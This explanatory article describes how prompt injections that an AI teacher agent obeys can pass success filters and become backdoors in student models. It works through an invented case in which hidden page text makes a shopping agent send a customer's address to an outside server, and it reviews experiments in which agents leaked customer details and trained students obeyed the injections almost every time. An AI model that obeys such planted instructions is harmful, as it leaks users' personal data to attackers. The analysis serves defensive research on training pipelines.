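# How prompt injections can become permanent when AI agents are trained on their own successful runs

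## How can a one-time prompt injection end up in a model's weights?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and carries them out with tools such as a web browser, a command line or a shop's ordering system. In a prompt injection attack, someone places instructions in a web page, a file or a tool's output, and the agent obeys them as if they came from its user. An injection normally affects one session, but training can make it last longer. Developers often train agents on records of earlier runs, usually keeping the runs that completed their task. If an agent follows the attacker's instruction and also finishes its real task, the record can pass the developer's check. The next model then trains on the action the attacker wanted along with the rest of the run.

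### Agents and their trajectories

A language model on its own answers a question in one pass, while an agent works in a loop. It picks an action, carries it out, reads the result and picks the next one. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) splits this loop into eight stages, from taking in the request to reviewing the result, though simple agents skip some of them.

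The full record of one attempt at a task is a trajectory, or run. In the notation that Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) use in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, it looks like this:

$$\tau = (s,\ u,\ (a_0, o_0),\ (a_1, o_1),\ \ldots,\ (a_T, o_T))$$

Here *s* stands for the developer's standing instructions, *u* for the task, *a* for the agent's action at each step and *o* for the observation that followed, such as the text of a web page or an error message. The agent wrote the actions, but the observations came from outside, so anyone who can edit a web page the agent reads can write part of the record.

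Trajectories can be long. The web-search runs used to train NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) average 12 tool calls each, and *Marathoner* (Zhang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 1,000 in a single run on very hard programming tasks. Few developers could read tens of thousands of trajectories, so automatic checks sort most of them.

### Why an injection works, and why it normally ends

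A model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a web page as one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text. Labels in the sequence mark where each part came from, and the model learns during training to give the parts different authority. The model's architecture does not enforce this learned tendency, so a sentence on a web page can still work as an instruction.

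Early work on prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the user. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) described an indirect form, in which a third party plants instructions where a model is likely to retrieve them. They argued that applications that retrieve outside text blur the line between data and instructions, and they likened processing such text to running a stranger's code. In one demonstration, Microsoft's Bing Chat read the page a user had open and was affected by instructions on it that the user could not see. An attacker could also plant instructions in an email to an assistant that reads mail, or in a code repository from which a programming tool imports files. They listed theft of personal data among the possible aims. An assistant that can read private messages and send new ones already has the capabilities needed for such a theft,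 and the attacker needs no access to the model and little technical skill.

The damage from a prompt injection usually ends with the session. A model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour, do not change while people use it. Once the session closes, the planted text is no longer in the model's input, and the attacker has to get the agent to read it again. Greshake and colleagues noted one exception, in which an agent copies the injected text into a saved memory. Training the model on the compromised run is another exception, and it changes the weights.

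### Training on successful runs

Developers use supervised fine-tuning to train a model on records. A developer takes a model already trained on general text and trains it further on examples of the output they want. For each token in an example, the training program computes the probability that the model would have produced it, then adjusts the weights to raise that probability, so the model learns to imitate the examples whatever they contain.

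Paying people to write good examples is expensive, so researchers began generating them with models. In *STaR* (2022), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues had a six-billion-parameter model write out its reasoning on a set of questions. They kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer, without checking the steps, fine-tuned the original model on it, and repeated the cycle with the improved model. The final model scored 72.5% on a multiple-choice test of common sense, about level with the 73.0% scored by a model 30 times larger that had been trained to answer directly. *STaR* openly states its assumption that reasoning that reaches a correct answer is better than reasoning that does not.

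Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, scored responses instead of marking them right or wrong. They sampled several responses to each prompt, kept the one that a separate model of human preferences ranked highest, fine-tuned on it and repeated the process. Later that year, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, in *Beyond Human Data*, returned to a yes-or-no signal to train Google's PaLM 2 models on competition mathematics and programming. Their method, ReST-EM, worked better than fine-tuning on human-written solutions. But because it judged solutions by their results, faulty reasoning could pass. When they tried a variant from *STaR*, in which the model sees the correct answer before it writes its reasoning, substantially more solutions had the right answer but wrong reasoning.

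Agent developers adapted the recipe by using whole runs instead of answers. They generate many attempts, discard the failures and fine-tune on the rest. This is called rejection sampling, and Slinko and colleagues describe it as a standard method for training agents. On software-repair tasks, a run stays in the training set if the repaired program passes its tests. This rule removes about 61% of the records in *SWE-smith*, a 2025 dataset of such runs.

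Developers have good reason to accept the loss. In *daVinci-Agency* (2026), training on unfiltered runs lowered a model's average score from 0.405 to 0.205, while training on filtered runs raised it to 0.421. Slinko and colleagues saw a much smaller gap. Their student model solved 30.9% of test problems after training only on successful runs, and 28.5% when the training data also included failed runs. The size of the benefit varies with the data, but filtering helped in both cases.

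Little is known about how the largest developers choose their training data. Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) note in *OpenThoughts-Agent* that the DeepSeek V4 paper has more than 50 pages on the model and two paragraphs on its training data. The training recipes published in 2026 still select for successful runs. Zhang and colleagues ran a strong model, Kimi K3, on 53,000 programming tasks through three agent programs, then fine-tuned a nine-billion-parameter model on only the 40,820 runs that passed every test.

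### One shopping run, stage by stage

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) coined the term "environment poisoning" for the attack that exploits this pipeline. An attacker plants injections where a developer collects runs, which corrupts the training data without the attacker touching the dataset. The researchers also carried out the attack in controlled experiments. The following invented example shows how it works.

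A company wants a small, cheap shopping agent. The company begins by writing tasks, each with an automatic check. In one task, a customer wants a desk lamp for under 40 dollars, delivered to her home. The check looks up the order in the shop's database and confirms the product, price and delivery address.

Next, a teacher model attempts the tasks, producing the trajectories that a student model will train on. The teacher and student can be the same model at different times, as in *STaR*, or a strong model and a cheaper one, as in *Marathoner*. Here the teacher opens three product pages. The code of one page contains an instruction, invisible to shoppers, to send the customer's address to an outside server. The teacher sends the address, then picks a suitable lamp and places the order. Sending the address is a side action, meaning something the agent did in addition to the task that the customer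 didn't ask for.

An injection can reach the weights this way only if the teacher reads something that an outsider can write, which current pipelines allow. The teacher for the search data in *Nemotron 3 Super* ran live web searches, and the results remain in the training records. Zhang and colleagues left network access on in all the sandboxes, the isolated computers in which their teacher worked. Both setups exposed the teacher to outside text, but that isn't evidence that an injection got in.

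The logging software now stores the run. It records the product page, including the invisible text, as an observation. It records the request to the outside server as an action, and the order a few steps later as another action. All three entries look alike in the log.

The run then passes the success filter because the database holds the right lamp at the right price for the right address. The filter doesn't check outgoing requests. In *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain*, a plain-language account of their work, Boisvert, Puri and Drouin locate the problem at this step, where the pipeline records the bad action as valid training data because the agent still completes its main task.

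Real filters often involve more than a single database check. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), which trains an agent for weather reporting, requires a fully correct answer, at least one call to the tool that the question calls for, no infrastructure failure and valid formatting. Among qualifying runs, it prefers those with fewer errors and fewer turns. Raoof and colleagues found that their student models improved when they favoured runs with more turns, so a preference based on length could slightly raise or lower the chance that a run with an extra step is selected. None of these rules checks whether the user wanted each action.

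Some developers also check how the agent behaved during a successful run. In *Nemotron 3 Super*, a model judge assesses both the outcome and the process of customer-service runs before successful ones go into training. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) compares filtering by outcome with filtering by behaviour, using agents that train other models. After training on runs filtered only by outcome, the agent completed at least one successful training run in 10 of 12 settings. When the filter considered behaviour, with or without the outcome, it did so in all 12. This comparison measured reliability, though, and a judge that looks for clumsy work may not reject a run that includes a well-formed request to the wrong server.

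In the lamp case no such judge exists, and the run goes into fine-tuning. The quantity that training minimises is, in slightly simplified notation,

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i}\sum_{t} w_{i,t}\,\log p_\theta\big(a_{i,t} \mid \text{everything before step } t \text{ in run } i\big)$$

where θ stands for the student's weights and *w* for the importance of step *t* in run *i*. Ordinary rejection sampling sets *w* to 1 for every step of a successful run. Sending the address therefore counts as much, token for token, as paying for the lamp.

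The formula sums over actions only. Developers routinely leave observations out of it, and *ActICL* (2026) describes the practice explicitly. Prompts and tool outputs serve as context, and the model trains only on tokens that it generated itself. The student therefore never practises writing the attacker's text, but that text is still in the context while the student practises the action that came next. The example teaches the student to send the address after reading a page like this one.

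Developers know that successful runs contain bad steps. The page-clicking agent in *EvoCUA* (2026) trains on successful runs in which a judge model has masked redundant steps, because such runs are often noisy. Slinko and colleagues had a critic model label the steps of 5,000 successful runs, and it marked 4.1% of them as harmful, meaning that they led away from the solution. The true share could well be higher, since the critic caught only 28% of the steps that human labelers marked as harmful, though a harmful step such as a wrong file edit is far less serious than data theft. In their main method, they kept full weight on every step of the successful runs. When they also masked the harmful steps in those runs, the student's score dropped from 32.2% to 29.4%, so a developer who cares about scores has little incentive to remove them.

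Finally, the company deploys the student. Many developers first add a round of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for the result. Experiments would have to show whether this removes a side action. Suppose it doesn't. Months after the teacher's session ended, a new customer asks for a kettle, and the agent opens a page with similar text and sends her address away.

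### Three conditions

The student learned the injected action from the lamp run because the teacher complied with the injection, the filter kept the run, and enough examples reached the student to change its behaviour. Each step can fail on its own. The teacher may ignore the planted text. It may obey the text but then fail its original task, in which case the filter discards the run and the student never trains on it. Or the student may see too few examples for its behaviour to change much.

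The first two conditions determine how many bad examples reach the student:

$$n = N \times e \times c \times k$$

The number of poisoned examples is *N* × *e* × *c* × *k*, where *N* is the number of runs, *e* the share in which the teacher meets an injection, *c* the share of those in which it complies, and *k* the share of complying runs that pass the filter. With invented numbers, 50,000 runs, 1% exposure, 20% compliance and a 50% pass rate give 50 poisoned examples. If any one factor is near zero, almost no poisoned examples reach the training data. The third condition is that the student can learn something from 50 examples, which this calculation can't show.

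### Backdoors and how to measure them

If the student sends addresses away only when a certain cue is present, it has learned a backdoor, and the cue is called the trigger. Boisvert and colleagues define a backdoor as a policy that acts maliciously when the observation contains the trigger and normally when it does not. In the shopping case, the trigger might be the planted instruction itself or a harmless-looking phrase that stood next to it on the page. In an ordinary test without the trigger, the student would look like a competent shopping agent.

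Researchers therefore report two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of test tasks in which the agent performs the attacker's action, and the task success rate is the share it completes. One run can count towards both. Boisvert and colleagues count an attack only if the agent calls the malicious tool with the attacker's chosen address, which would actually leak the data. If the company tested its agent on 200 shopping tasks with the trigger present, and the agent sent the address in 150 and bought the right product in 90, the attack success rate would be 75% and the task success rate 45%.

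The difference in attack success rate between the student and a comparable model not trained on the poisoned runs is a better measure of the harm from training than the student's rate alone. A high rate in the student does not prove that training caused it, because a model without that training may also follow the injection some of the time.

### How this differs from editing the dataset

An attacker can get a similar result more directly by posing as a data supplier and offering the developer finished trajectories, which Boisvert and colleagues treat as a separate threat. The attacker writes both the observation and the action, so the attack doesn't require a teacher model to follow an injection. The attacker also decides how many bad examples to include. The hard part is getting a developer to use the data.

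An attacker who controls only a web page has much less influence. They cannot choose which runs take place, have to get past both the teacher and the filter, and may never find out whether the attack worked. Some knowledge of the agent helps, since a request in a format that the agent's tools do not accept produces an error and teaches the student nothing useful to the attacker. But the attacker needs no access to the company, because environment poisoning can affect a late stage of training through published content alone. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) makes the usual distinction between stages, which environment poisoning does not fit: an outsider can poison pretraining, the first and most general stage, by putting text on the public web, whereas poisoning the later stages requires access to some component of the pipeline.

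The attacker may not even need to intend for the injection to end up in a model's weights. Text planted to rob live shopping agents will work just as well on a teacher model that encounters it, even if the attacker doesn't know that anyone is collecting training data.

A developer can guard against a doctored dataset by buying only from trusted suppliers or by checking that no one has altered a file. The lamp run would pass both checks, because the company's own teacher produced it on the company's own machines and the log accurately records what the teacher did.

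## Which side actions survive a success filter?

A success filter discards a run when the side action spoils something the filter checks. The lamp run passed because its filter checked only the order. Other filters check more, or something else, so a side action that passes one can fail another. What a filter checks also affects how often runs with the side action pass compared with runs without it, which determines whether the side action becomes more or less common in the training data.

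### What the checks inspect

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents, uses a strict check. The agent works for an online shop or an airline, with database tools and a policy document, and talks to a customer played by another model. Each task has exactly one correct outcome. When the conversation ends, a program checks that the final database is identical to the one the correct actions would have produced, and that the agent's replies contain the facts the customer needed. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and to know how much money two options would save. The run passes only if the database shows the return and no other change, and the replies contain 54.04 and 41.64.

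If an injection made the agent issue a refund or cancel somebody's order, the run would fail, even if the agent also did everything the customer asked. But the agent could open another customer's record or use a tool that sends data outside the shop and still pass, because neither action changes the database. Extra sentences in a reply wouldn't make the run fail either, as long as the required figures are there. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that passing may be necessary but not sufficient for a good run. Their example is an agent that makes the right return without first asking the customer to confirm it.

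Checks on web tasks tend to be narrower. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) contains 812 tasks on working copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system. When a task asks for information, the agent's answer must match a reference answer exactly, contain certain words, or mean the same as the reference according to a language model. When a task changes something, a short program called a locator fetches the relevant page or record, and the check searches it for keywords. In one task, for example, the agent must ask a forum whether a visitor needs a car in New York. The locator finds the latest post, and the check confirms that it is in the right forum and contains the right words.

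This check covers one post, not the whole database, so a run can pass even if the agent also edits the user's profile or adds a file to a repository that the task never mentions. If the side action is a second forum post, whether the run passes depends on which post came last. If a side action takes the agent away from its task, the run usually fails, because some checks test the address of the page where the run ended, and others test for a record that the agent would not have created if it never returned to the task.

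For programming agents, the usual check is a test suite, a set of small programs that run the repaired code and compare its results with the expected ones. Tests catch side actions that break something they exercise, such as deleting a file the program needs. They don't normally record which files the agent read, which addresses it contacted or whether it left behind an unused file. An added line of code also passes if it doesn't change any tested result. A developer could also check network traffic or the list of changed files, but would have to add those checks separately.

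In *Agent Lightning v1.0*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a further complication with coding runs. They trained a coding agent with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for the outcome of each run. The software around the model sometimes summarises the history or hands work to a subagent. Both split the record of a run into separate training samples, 2.4 on average. Every sample receives the reward of the whole run, so a sample that contained only some file reading and a side action would get the same reward as the one containing the bug fix.

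All these checks start from a task written in advance. *NNetNav* (Murty, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) instead derives the task from the run, and *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert and colleagues) followed this method to collect its web runs. A model explores a website while playing a certain kind of user. Every four steps, a labeller writes an instruction that would explain what the explorer has done so far, and a scorer grades how well the run fits that instruction. If the grade is too low, the exploration stops. Otherwise, the instruction and the run become a training example. The same language model plays all these roles with different prompts.

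The labeller and the scorer read short descriptions of the actions, one or two sentences each, instead of the full log. Another call to the model writes each description by comparing the page before and after the action. That call also receives the action itself, so it might mention a request to an outside server. But it is instructed to describe changes to the page, and such a request may change nothing visible. The scoring is also lenient, since the scorer's prompt allows four points out of five for a run with minor errors or for a task that is more than 70% complete.

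If the descriptions do mention the side action, the labeller may treat it as part of what the user wanted, because its job is to find an instruction that fits the run. The student would then learn to perform the action when asked, which is less useful to an attacker than learning to do it unasked. A run in which the agent strayed to another website could pass the filter in the same way, if the labeller gave it an instruction to visit that website.

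Because exploration in NNetNav is aimless, Murty and colleagues add a step after the scoring. They show the model each saved page again with the new instruction and have it write the action it would now take. The student is trained on these new actions. The model therefore sees an injected page twice, and only its second response enters the training data. It might follow the injection while exploring and ignore it the second time. It might also ignore the injection at first and follow it the second time, which would put a side action in the dataset that the scorer had never graded.

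Even without an attacker, many successful runs contain something that a careful reviewer would reject. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) had GPT-5 grade τ-bench runs by three models on six further points, such as whether the agent followed the company's policy and reported data accurately. Between 27% and 78% of the successful runs failed on at least one point. The researchers read all 131 such runs from the airline tasks and agreed with the grader about 94% of the time. On the shop tasks, GPT-5 completed 79% under the ordinary database check and 58% under the stricter one, while Mistral-Large-3 dropped from 68% to 16%. The failures were ordinary mistakes, such as invented prices and misquoted rules, and none of the models exposed personal data. The results therefore don't measure how often agents obey injections, but they show how much a database check can miss.

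### The selection ratio

Suppose a developer collects many runs and keeps the successful ones. Let *S* mean that a run contains the side action, and *R* that it completes its task. Bayes' rule gives the share of the kept runs that contain the side action:

$$P(S \mid R) = \frac{P(S)\,P(R \mid S)}{P(R)}$$

Here *P*(*S*) is the share before filtering, *P*(*R* | *S*) is the success rate of runs with the side action, and *P*(*R*) is the success rate of all runs together. The rule is easier to use with odds, meaning the number of runs with the side action divided by the number without it:

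$$\frac{P(S \mid R)}{P(\text{not } S \mid R)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(\text{not } S)} \times \frac{P(R \mid S)}{P(R \mid \text{not } S)}$$

The last fraction is the selection ratio: the success rate of runs with the side action divided by the success rate of runs without it. At a ratio of 1, the filter leaves the side action's share unchanged. The share rises if the ratio is above 1 and falls if it is below 1.

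This result is derived rather than found by experiment, and it holds whatever the reason for the difference in success rates. The side action doesn't have to help the agent succeed. For example, if the attacker's page belongs to a shop whose tasks are easy, the injected runs will succeed more often than average, and the filter will keep a larger share of them.

The ratio is likely to be near 1 when the side action doesn't change anything the check inspects. In the τ-bench part of *Malice in Agentland*, a tool's output contained an instruction to pass the customer's details to a second tool, which looked like a compliance log. The agent could make that call and carry on with the order, with only an extra step and perhaps some distraction.

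An unauthorised refund should have a ratio close to zero on τ-bench, because it changes the database. Redirection is also unlikely to survive the filter. An agent that Boisvert and colleagues trained to go to an attacker's website completed only 5% of its tasks.

The ratio would be above 1 if a page withheld its content until the agent obeyed, because only agents that complied could finish. Boisvert and colleagues used a milder version on their web pages, a hidden notice claiming that the content was unavailable until the agent registered its goal at a given address. An agent that ignored the notice could carry on, but one that believed it and gave up would fail, so the claim alone could push the ratio above 1.

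Filtering has little effect on the whole dataset if few runs meet the page, because obeying only restores the success rate a run would have on an ordinary page. Suppose 200 of 10,000 runs meet a page that really does withhold its content unless the agent obeys, and 180 of them obey. The 20 that refuse all fail, and 40% of all other runs succeed. Filtering then raises the share of runs with the side action from 90% to 100% among those that met the page, but leaves it at 1.8% in the whole dataset.

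The ratio also can't exceed 1 divided by the success rate of the other runs, because no group of runs can succeed more than 100% of the time. If the other runs succeed 40% of the time, the highest possible ratio is 2.5. If they succeed 90% of the time, it is about 1.1. So when the teacher is strong, a filter can increase the share of a side action only slightly, though it can still reduce it to zero.

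*Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that flawed mathematical reasoning reaches the right answer with only a small probability ε. If a share α of solutions has valid reasoning, the average reward is about α + ε(1 − α), and the selection ratio for flawed reasoning is roughly ε. Since ε is far below 1, keeping only correct answers should remove most flawed reasoning. But in the paper's sample of 2,000 responses from a seven-billion-parameter maths model, Claude judged that 26% of those with correct answers still contained flawed reasoning. Side actions such as sending an address to a server should pass a success filter even more easily, because they don't stop an agent from buying a lamp, whereas a mistake in a calculation makes the right answer less likely.

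### A worked example

Take 10,000 runs with invented numbers. In 900 of them the teacher opens a page that contains an injection, and in 180 of those it obeys. The other 9,820 runs succeed 40% of the time, so the filter keeps 3,928 of them. The result for the side action depends on how often the 180 succeed:

| Success rate of runs with the side action | Selection ratio | Number kept | Share of all kept runs |
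|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 | 36 | 0.9% |
| 40% | 1 | 72 | 1.8% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 108 | 2.7% |

Before filtering, 1.8% of runs contained the side action. The number of these runs falls in every row, since a filter can only discard runs. But a developer who needs 4,000 training runs may keep collecting until that many pass the filter, and then the number with the side action depends on their share of the runs that pass. The finished dataset would contain about 36, 72 or 107 of them, depending on the row.

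### Measured pass rates

To calculate a selection ratio, researchers have to record how often the attack and the task succeed in the same run. Boisvert, Bansal and colleagues (2025) report this as the "stealth rate" in *DoomArena*. They added attacks to τ-bench and WebArena and tested three models that are now old: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the shop tasks, an injection in the product catalogue sought personal details such as the customer's name and postcode. In the airline tasks, the attacker was the customer, who pressed the agent for compensation it wasn't allowed to give. The airline attack isn't a prompt injection in the sense used here, but it shows what happens to a side action that changes the database.

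The success rates below follow from their published figures for agents without defences. The ratio compares the first two columns.

| Setting and model | Success with the side action | Success without it, attack present | Selection ratio | Success with no attack present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, GPT-4o | 43% | 37% | 1.14 | 51% |
| Shop, GPT-4o mini | 17% | 14% | 1.16 | 20% |
| Shop, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46% | 50% | 0.92 | 67% |
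| Airline, GPT-4o | 5% | 43% | 0.10 | 47% |

In the shop, agents that leaked the customer's details finished the job about as often as agents that didn't. Each model attempted 115 tasks three times, which is too few to separate these ratios from 1. The 95% interval is roughly 0.9 to 1.5 for GPT-4o and 0.7 to 1.2 for Claude. The airline result is much clearer, because GPT-4o completed the task in only two of the roughly 44 runs where it gave the forbidden compensation.

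The shop ratios may be slightly high because a run that goes wrong early, for reasons unrelated to the leak, may never reach the catalogue. It then counts as a failure without the side action. The filter would still favour runs with the leak, but the ratio could differ on other tasks.

The choice of comparison matters more, because every shop run in this experiment took place under attack, and the attack lowered the success rate even when the agent leaked nothing. In a real collection, only a few pages might contain injections, so most runs without the side action would be undisturbed. The last column is then the better comparison, and it lowers the shop ratios to between about 0.7 and 0.85. At those ratios, a success filter would somewhat reduce the leaks' share of the training data but leave most of it. Even this comparison is rough, because the tasks on which agents leak data may be harder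 or easier than average.

In *DoomArena*, when both the customer and the catalogue were malicious, attacks succeeded in 71% of GPT-4o's runs but in 86% of the runs that completed their task, which implies a ratio of about 2.5. This is weaker evidence than the results for single attacks, because few runs completed their task and Boisvert and colleagues left out trials in which the conditions for both attacks didn't arise.

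The web results were the opposite. On WebArena's copy of Reddit, hidden text in advertising banners made GPT-4o perform the attacker's action in 81% of tasks, and none of those runs completed its task. The stealth rate was also zero for the other two models, and for all three when the injection was in a pop-up. A success filter would have removed every run in which the attack succeeded. These uniform zeros may come from how the experiment handled runs after an attack, and they don't generalize to every web injection. In *Malice in Agentland*, more than a thousand poisoned training examples passed both the labeller and the scorer of an NNetNav-style pipeline. Boisvert and colleagues don't report how many there were before filtering, so we can't calculate a pass rate.

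### Several rounds of self-training

In self-training, the model trained in one round generates the training data for the next. Murty and colleagues ran one round with an eight-billion-parameter model, which explored the WebArena sites and then trained on 302 examples it had collected there. Its success rate rose from 1% to 5%. If the model had learned to obey an injection in that round, it would have started the next round with that habit.

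Extending the worked example to several rounds requires some strong assumptions: the injection stays in place, 900 of every 10,000 runs encounter it, the selection ratio doesn't change, and the student obeys the injection exactly as often as the runs it trained on.

At a ratio of 1.5, the first round keeps 108 runs that obeyed the injection. It also keeps 288 of the 720 runs that met the injection and ignored it. The student therefore sees obedience in 108 of 396 cases, or 27%, where the first teacher obeyed 20% of the time. With ρ for the selection ratio, the odds of obeying after *k* rounds are

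$$\text{odds}_k = \rho^k \times \text{odds}_0$$

and the share of encounters in which the agent obeys changes as follows:

| Rounds completed | Ratio 0.5 | Ratio 1 | Ratio 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 11% | 20% | 27% |
| 2 | 6% | 20% | 36% |
| 3 | 3% | 20% | 46% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 20% | 65% |

Even a ratio close to 1 changes obedience after enough rounds. Starting from 20%, five rounds would raise obedience to 32% at 1.14, the shop figure for GPT-4o, and lower it to 14% at Claude's 0.92.

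This calculation compares runs that obeyed an injection with runs that met the same injection and refused. By this measure, a page that withholds its content from agents that refuse is far more effective than it looked in a single round. If every run that refuses fails, the only runs with that page that pass the filter are ones that obeyed. A student that copies the rate of obedience in its training data will then obey every time after one round. The side action could still appear in at most 9% of all runs, because the rest never meet an injection, unless the student starts taking the action without one.

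The assumption about copying is the weakest. A student might learn the action from a few examples and then perform it almost always, or might not learn it at all. The ratio will probably also change as the student improves, because a higher success rate lowers the ceiling. And if the attacker's page disappears, later rounds will produce no new examples of an agent obeying it.

### Best-of-n, short runs and duplicates

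Many developers don't keep every successful run. They may choose one attempt per task, prefer shorter runs or remove duplicates. The effects below are predictions based on these rules, and experiments would have to confirm them.

In best-of-*n* selection, the teacher makes *n* attempts at a task and the developer keeps one. If the developer picks at random among the successful attempts, the selection ratio still applies within each task, but each solved task contributes only one run, however easy it is. Suppose the injected runs in the worked example succeeded 60% of the time only because their tasks were easy, and the teacher obeyed in every attempt at those tasks. With four attempts per task, at least one succeeds in 97% of the easy tasks and 87% of the others, so the ratio falls from 1.5 to about 1.1. Picking one attempt per task doesn't remove a difference in success rate between obeying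 and refusing within the same task, which can arise when a page withholds its content from agents that refuse.

When a model scores the attempts, a small preference can have a large effect. If half of the successful attempts contain the side action, a scorer choosing among three of them might always prefer one without it. The side action would then get through only when all three contain it, or one time in eight. If the scorer preferred the side action, perhaps because the run looked more thorough, it would get through seven times in eight. Murty and colleagues used best-of-three selection and broke ties arbitrarily. A scorer that can't detect the side action would often produce ties, and the side action would then become neither more nor less common.

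A preference for short runs works against side actions, which add at least one step. In the τ-bench runs that Cao and colleagues studied, agents made about seven or eight tool calls per shop task, so one extra call is a noticeable increase. If successful runs take between 8 and 16 steps, with each length equally likely, and the developer keeps the shorter of two, a run with one extra step would be kept about 40% of the time instead of 50%. The preference does nothing if the teacher obeyed the injection in every attempt, because there is no clean run to choose. A preference for longer runs, as in *OpenThoughts-Agent*, would favor side actions.

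Measuring wasted effort could be more precise than counting steps. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) evaluates agents on 191 long tasks by matching their tool calls to the evidence each task requires. A call that sent a customer's address to a stranger would match nothing and lower the agent's score. But the method also credits preparatory calls that make later evidence available, so a call that unlocked a withheld page might earn credit.

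Removing duplicate runs can lower or raise the share that contain the side action. If a developer compares the full text of the runs, those that met the same injection share a long identical passage, and the software may keep only a few of them. If the developer compares only the actions, the side action makes an injected run look different from clean runs of the same task. For example, if nine of ten successful attempts at a task have identical clean actions and one also has the side action, removing exact copies leaves one run of each kind, and the share with the side action rises from 10% to 50%.

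## What happened when injected runs were collected and trained on?

Only one published experiment appears to have traced an injection from a teacher model's environment into a student model's weights. Boisvert and colleagues released it in October 2025 as part of *Malice in Agentland* and presented the work at the ACM CAIS conference in May 2026. They exposed teacher models to injections while collecting training data, then fine-tuned smaller student models on that data. When tested with the same injections, the students followed them almost every time.

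The researchers also ran a simpler experiment, direct poisoning, in which they edited the bad actions directly into the training data. Because this skips the teacher, it can't show that an injection gets into a dataset. But it let them vary the number of bad examples, the size of the student and the attacker's aim, and most of what we know about those factors comes from this experiment.

### How the researchers collected the runs

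In the τ-bench shop, the injection was an instruction to send the customer's name, home address and email to a supposed compliance log. The training set had about 4,000 runs, and 200 of them (5%) contained the leak. The student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open seven-billion-parameter model from 2024, and the researchers tested it on 115 shop tasks that weren't in the training set.

On the WebArena sites, the injection was the hidden notice telling agents to register their goal at an outside address, so the leaked information was the user's request, not personal details. The researchers followed the NNetNav method, with hundreds of explorers that took up to 40 steps each. Llama 3.1 70B was used for the explorers, the labeller and the scorer. Of roughly 54,000 examples, 1,242 (about 2.3%) were poisoned examples that had passed the labeller and the scorer. The student model was Llama 3.1 8B.

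The standard NNetNav agent can click, type and move between pages, but it can't send data to an arbitrary address. Boisvert and colleagues added an action that does this, arguing that web agents would naturally have one. Without it, the agent couldn't have learned to leak data this way, though it might have learned to type the same information into a form.

The two datasets also use different units. A shop example is a whole conversation, while a web example in the NNetNav format is a single step, meaning one page and the action that followed. Since an explorer could see the notice on several pages during one run, the 1,242 web examples may come from far fewer runs.

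### What the students did afterwards

| Setting and student | Obeyed the injection, untrained | Obeyed it after training | Tasks completed, untrained | Tasks completed after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench shop, Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 100% | 22.6% | 43.8% |
| WebArena, Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 91.65% | 0.6% | 16.3% |

A developer looking only at the last two columns would see an improvement. The shop agent's success rate nearly doubled, and the web agent went from completing almost no tasks to completing one in six. These gains didn't come from the poisoned runs, since at least 95% of each training set was clean. In the shop, a student trained only on clean runs completed 41.7% of its tasks.

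Training added 83 percentage points to the untrained students' rate of 17% in the shop, and about 51 to their rate of 41% on the web. Boisvert and colleagues use the untrained rates to answer the objection, which they raise themselves, that the result is ordinary prompt injection and unrelated to training because the test used the same injection that the teacher had met.

The published margins of error for the shop tasks are under three points, which matches what we would expect if a single trained student attempted each of the 115 tasks three times. They therefore account for random variation in testing but not in training, and a second student trained on the same data could behave differently. Because the attack success rate was 100%, that second student would have to behave very differently to change the conclusion.

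### What the experiment didn't measure

Boisvert and colleagues report how many poisoned examples reached the student, but not how often the teacher encountered an injection, how often it followed one, or how many of those runs passed the filter. The round figure of 200 for the shop suggests that they chose the number of poisoned examples there. The web figure looks more like the number that happened to get through the pipeline.

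It's also unclear whether the 200 shop runs had to pass a success filter. In the direct-poisoning experiment, Qwen2.5-72B attempted 500 shop tasks ten times each, with GPT-4o playing the customer, and the researchers kept only the 4,000 runs that earned the full reward. They may well have filtered the injected runs in the same way, but their description of the environment-poisoning experiment mentions neither a success filter nor a pass rate.

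If the 4,000 runs were all the successes among those 5,000 attempts, the teacher succeeded 80% of the time. The selection ratio could then be at most 1.25, so the filter would have made even a side action that guaranteed success only slightly more common.

The web pipeline filtered its runs only with the labeller and the scorer, and no program checked the final state of the website. So the experiment shows that obeyed injections can survive model-based filtering and that a student can learn from them. The evidence that they survive a check on the outcome comes mainly from the *DoomArena* runs in which agents leaked a customer's details and still completed the order.

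### Did the obeyed injections cause the change?

The student trained on thousands of agent runs, a few of which contained an obeyed injection. To separate the effect of those few runs from the effect of training in general, the researchers would need to test the injection on a student trained only on clean runs. They had such a student for the shop, the one that completed 41.7% of its tasks, but they report no attack success rate for it, so we don't know how often it would have obeyed.

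Ordinary agent training can itself make a model more dangerous. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same two student models on harmless web-browsing runs, then asked them to carry out harmful tasks on the web. Llama 3.1 8B carried out 24% of the harmful tasks before training and 62% after, while Qwen2.5-7B went from 14% to 57%. Qwen's refusal rate also rose, from 3% to 13%, but it completed more harmful tasks because it failed at fewer of the ones it attempted.

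These figures give only a rough sense of scale, because an injection is different from a harmful request by the user. If clean training made the students more obedient to injections by the same amounts, 43 points for Qwen and 38 for Llama, the shop student would obey about 60% of the time and the web student about 79%, without training on any poisoned runs. The poisoned runs would then account for 40 points of the 83-point increase in the shop, but only about 13 points of the 51-point increase on the web.

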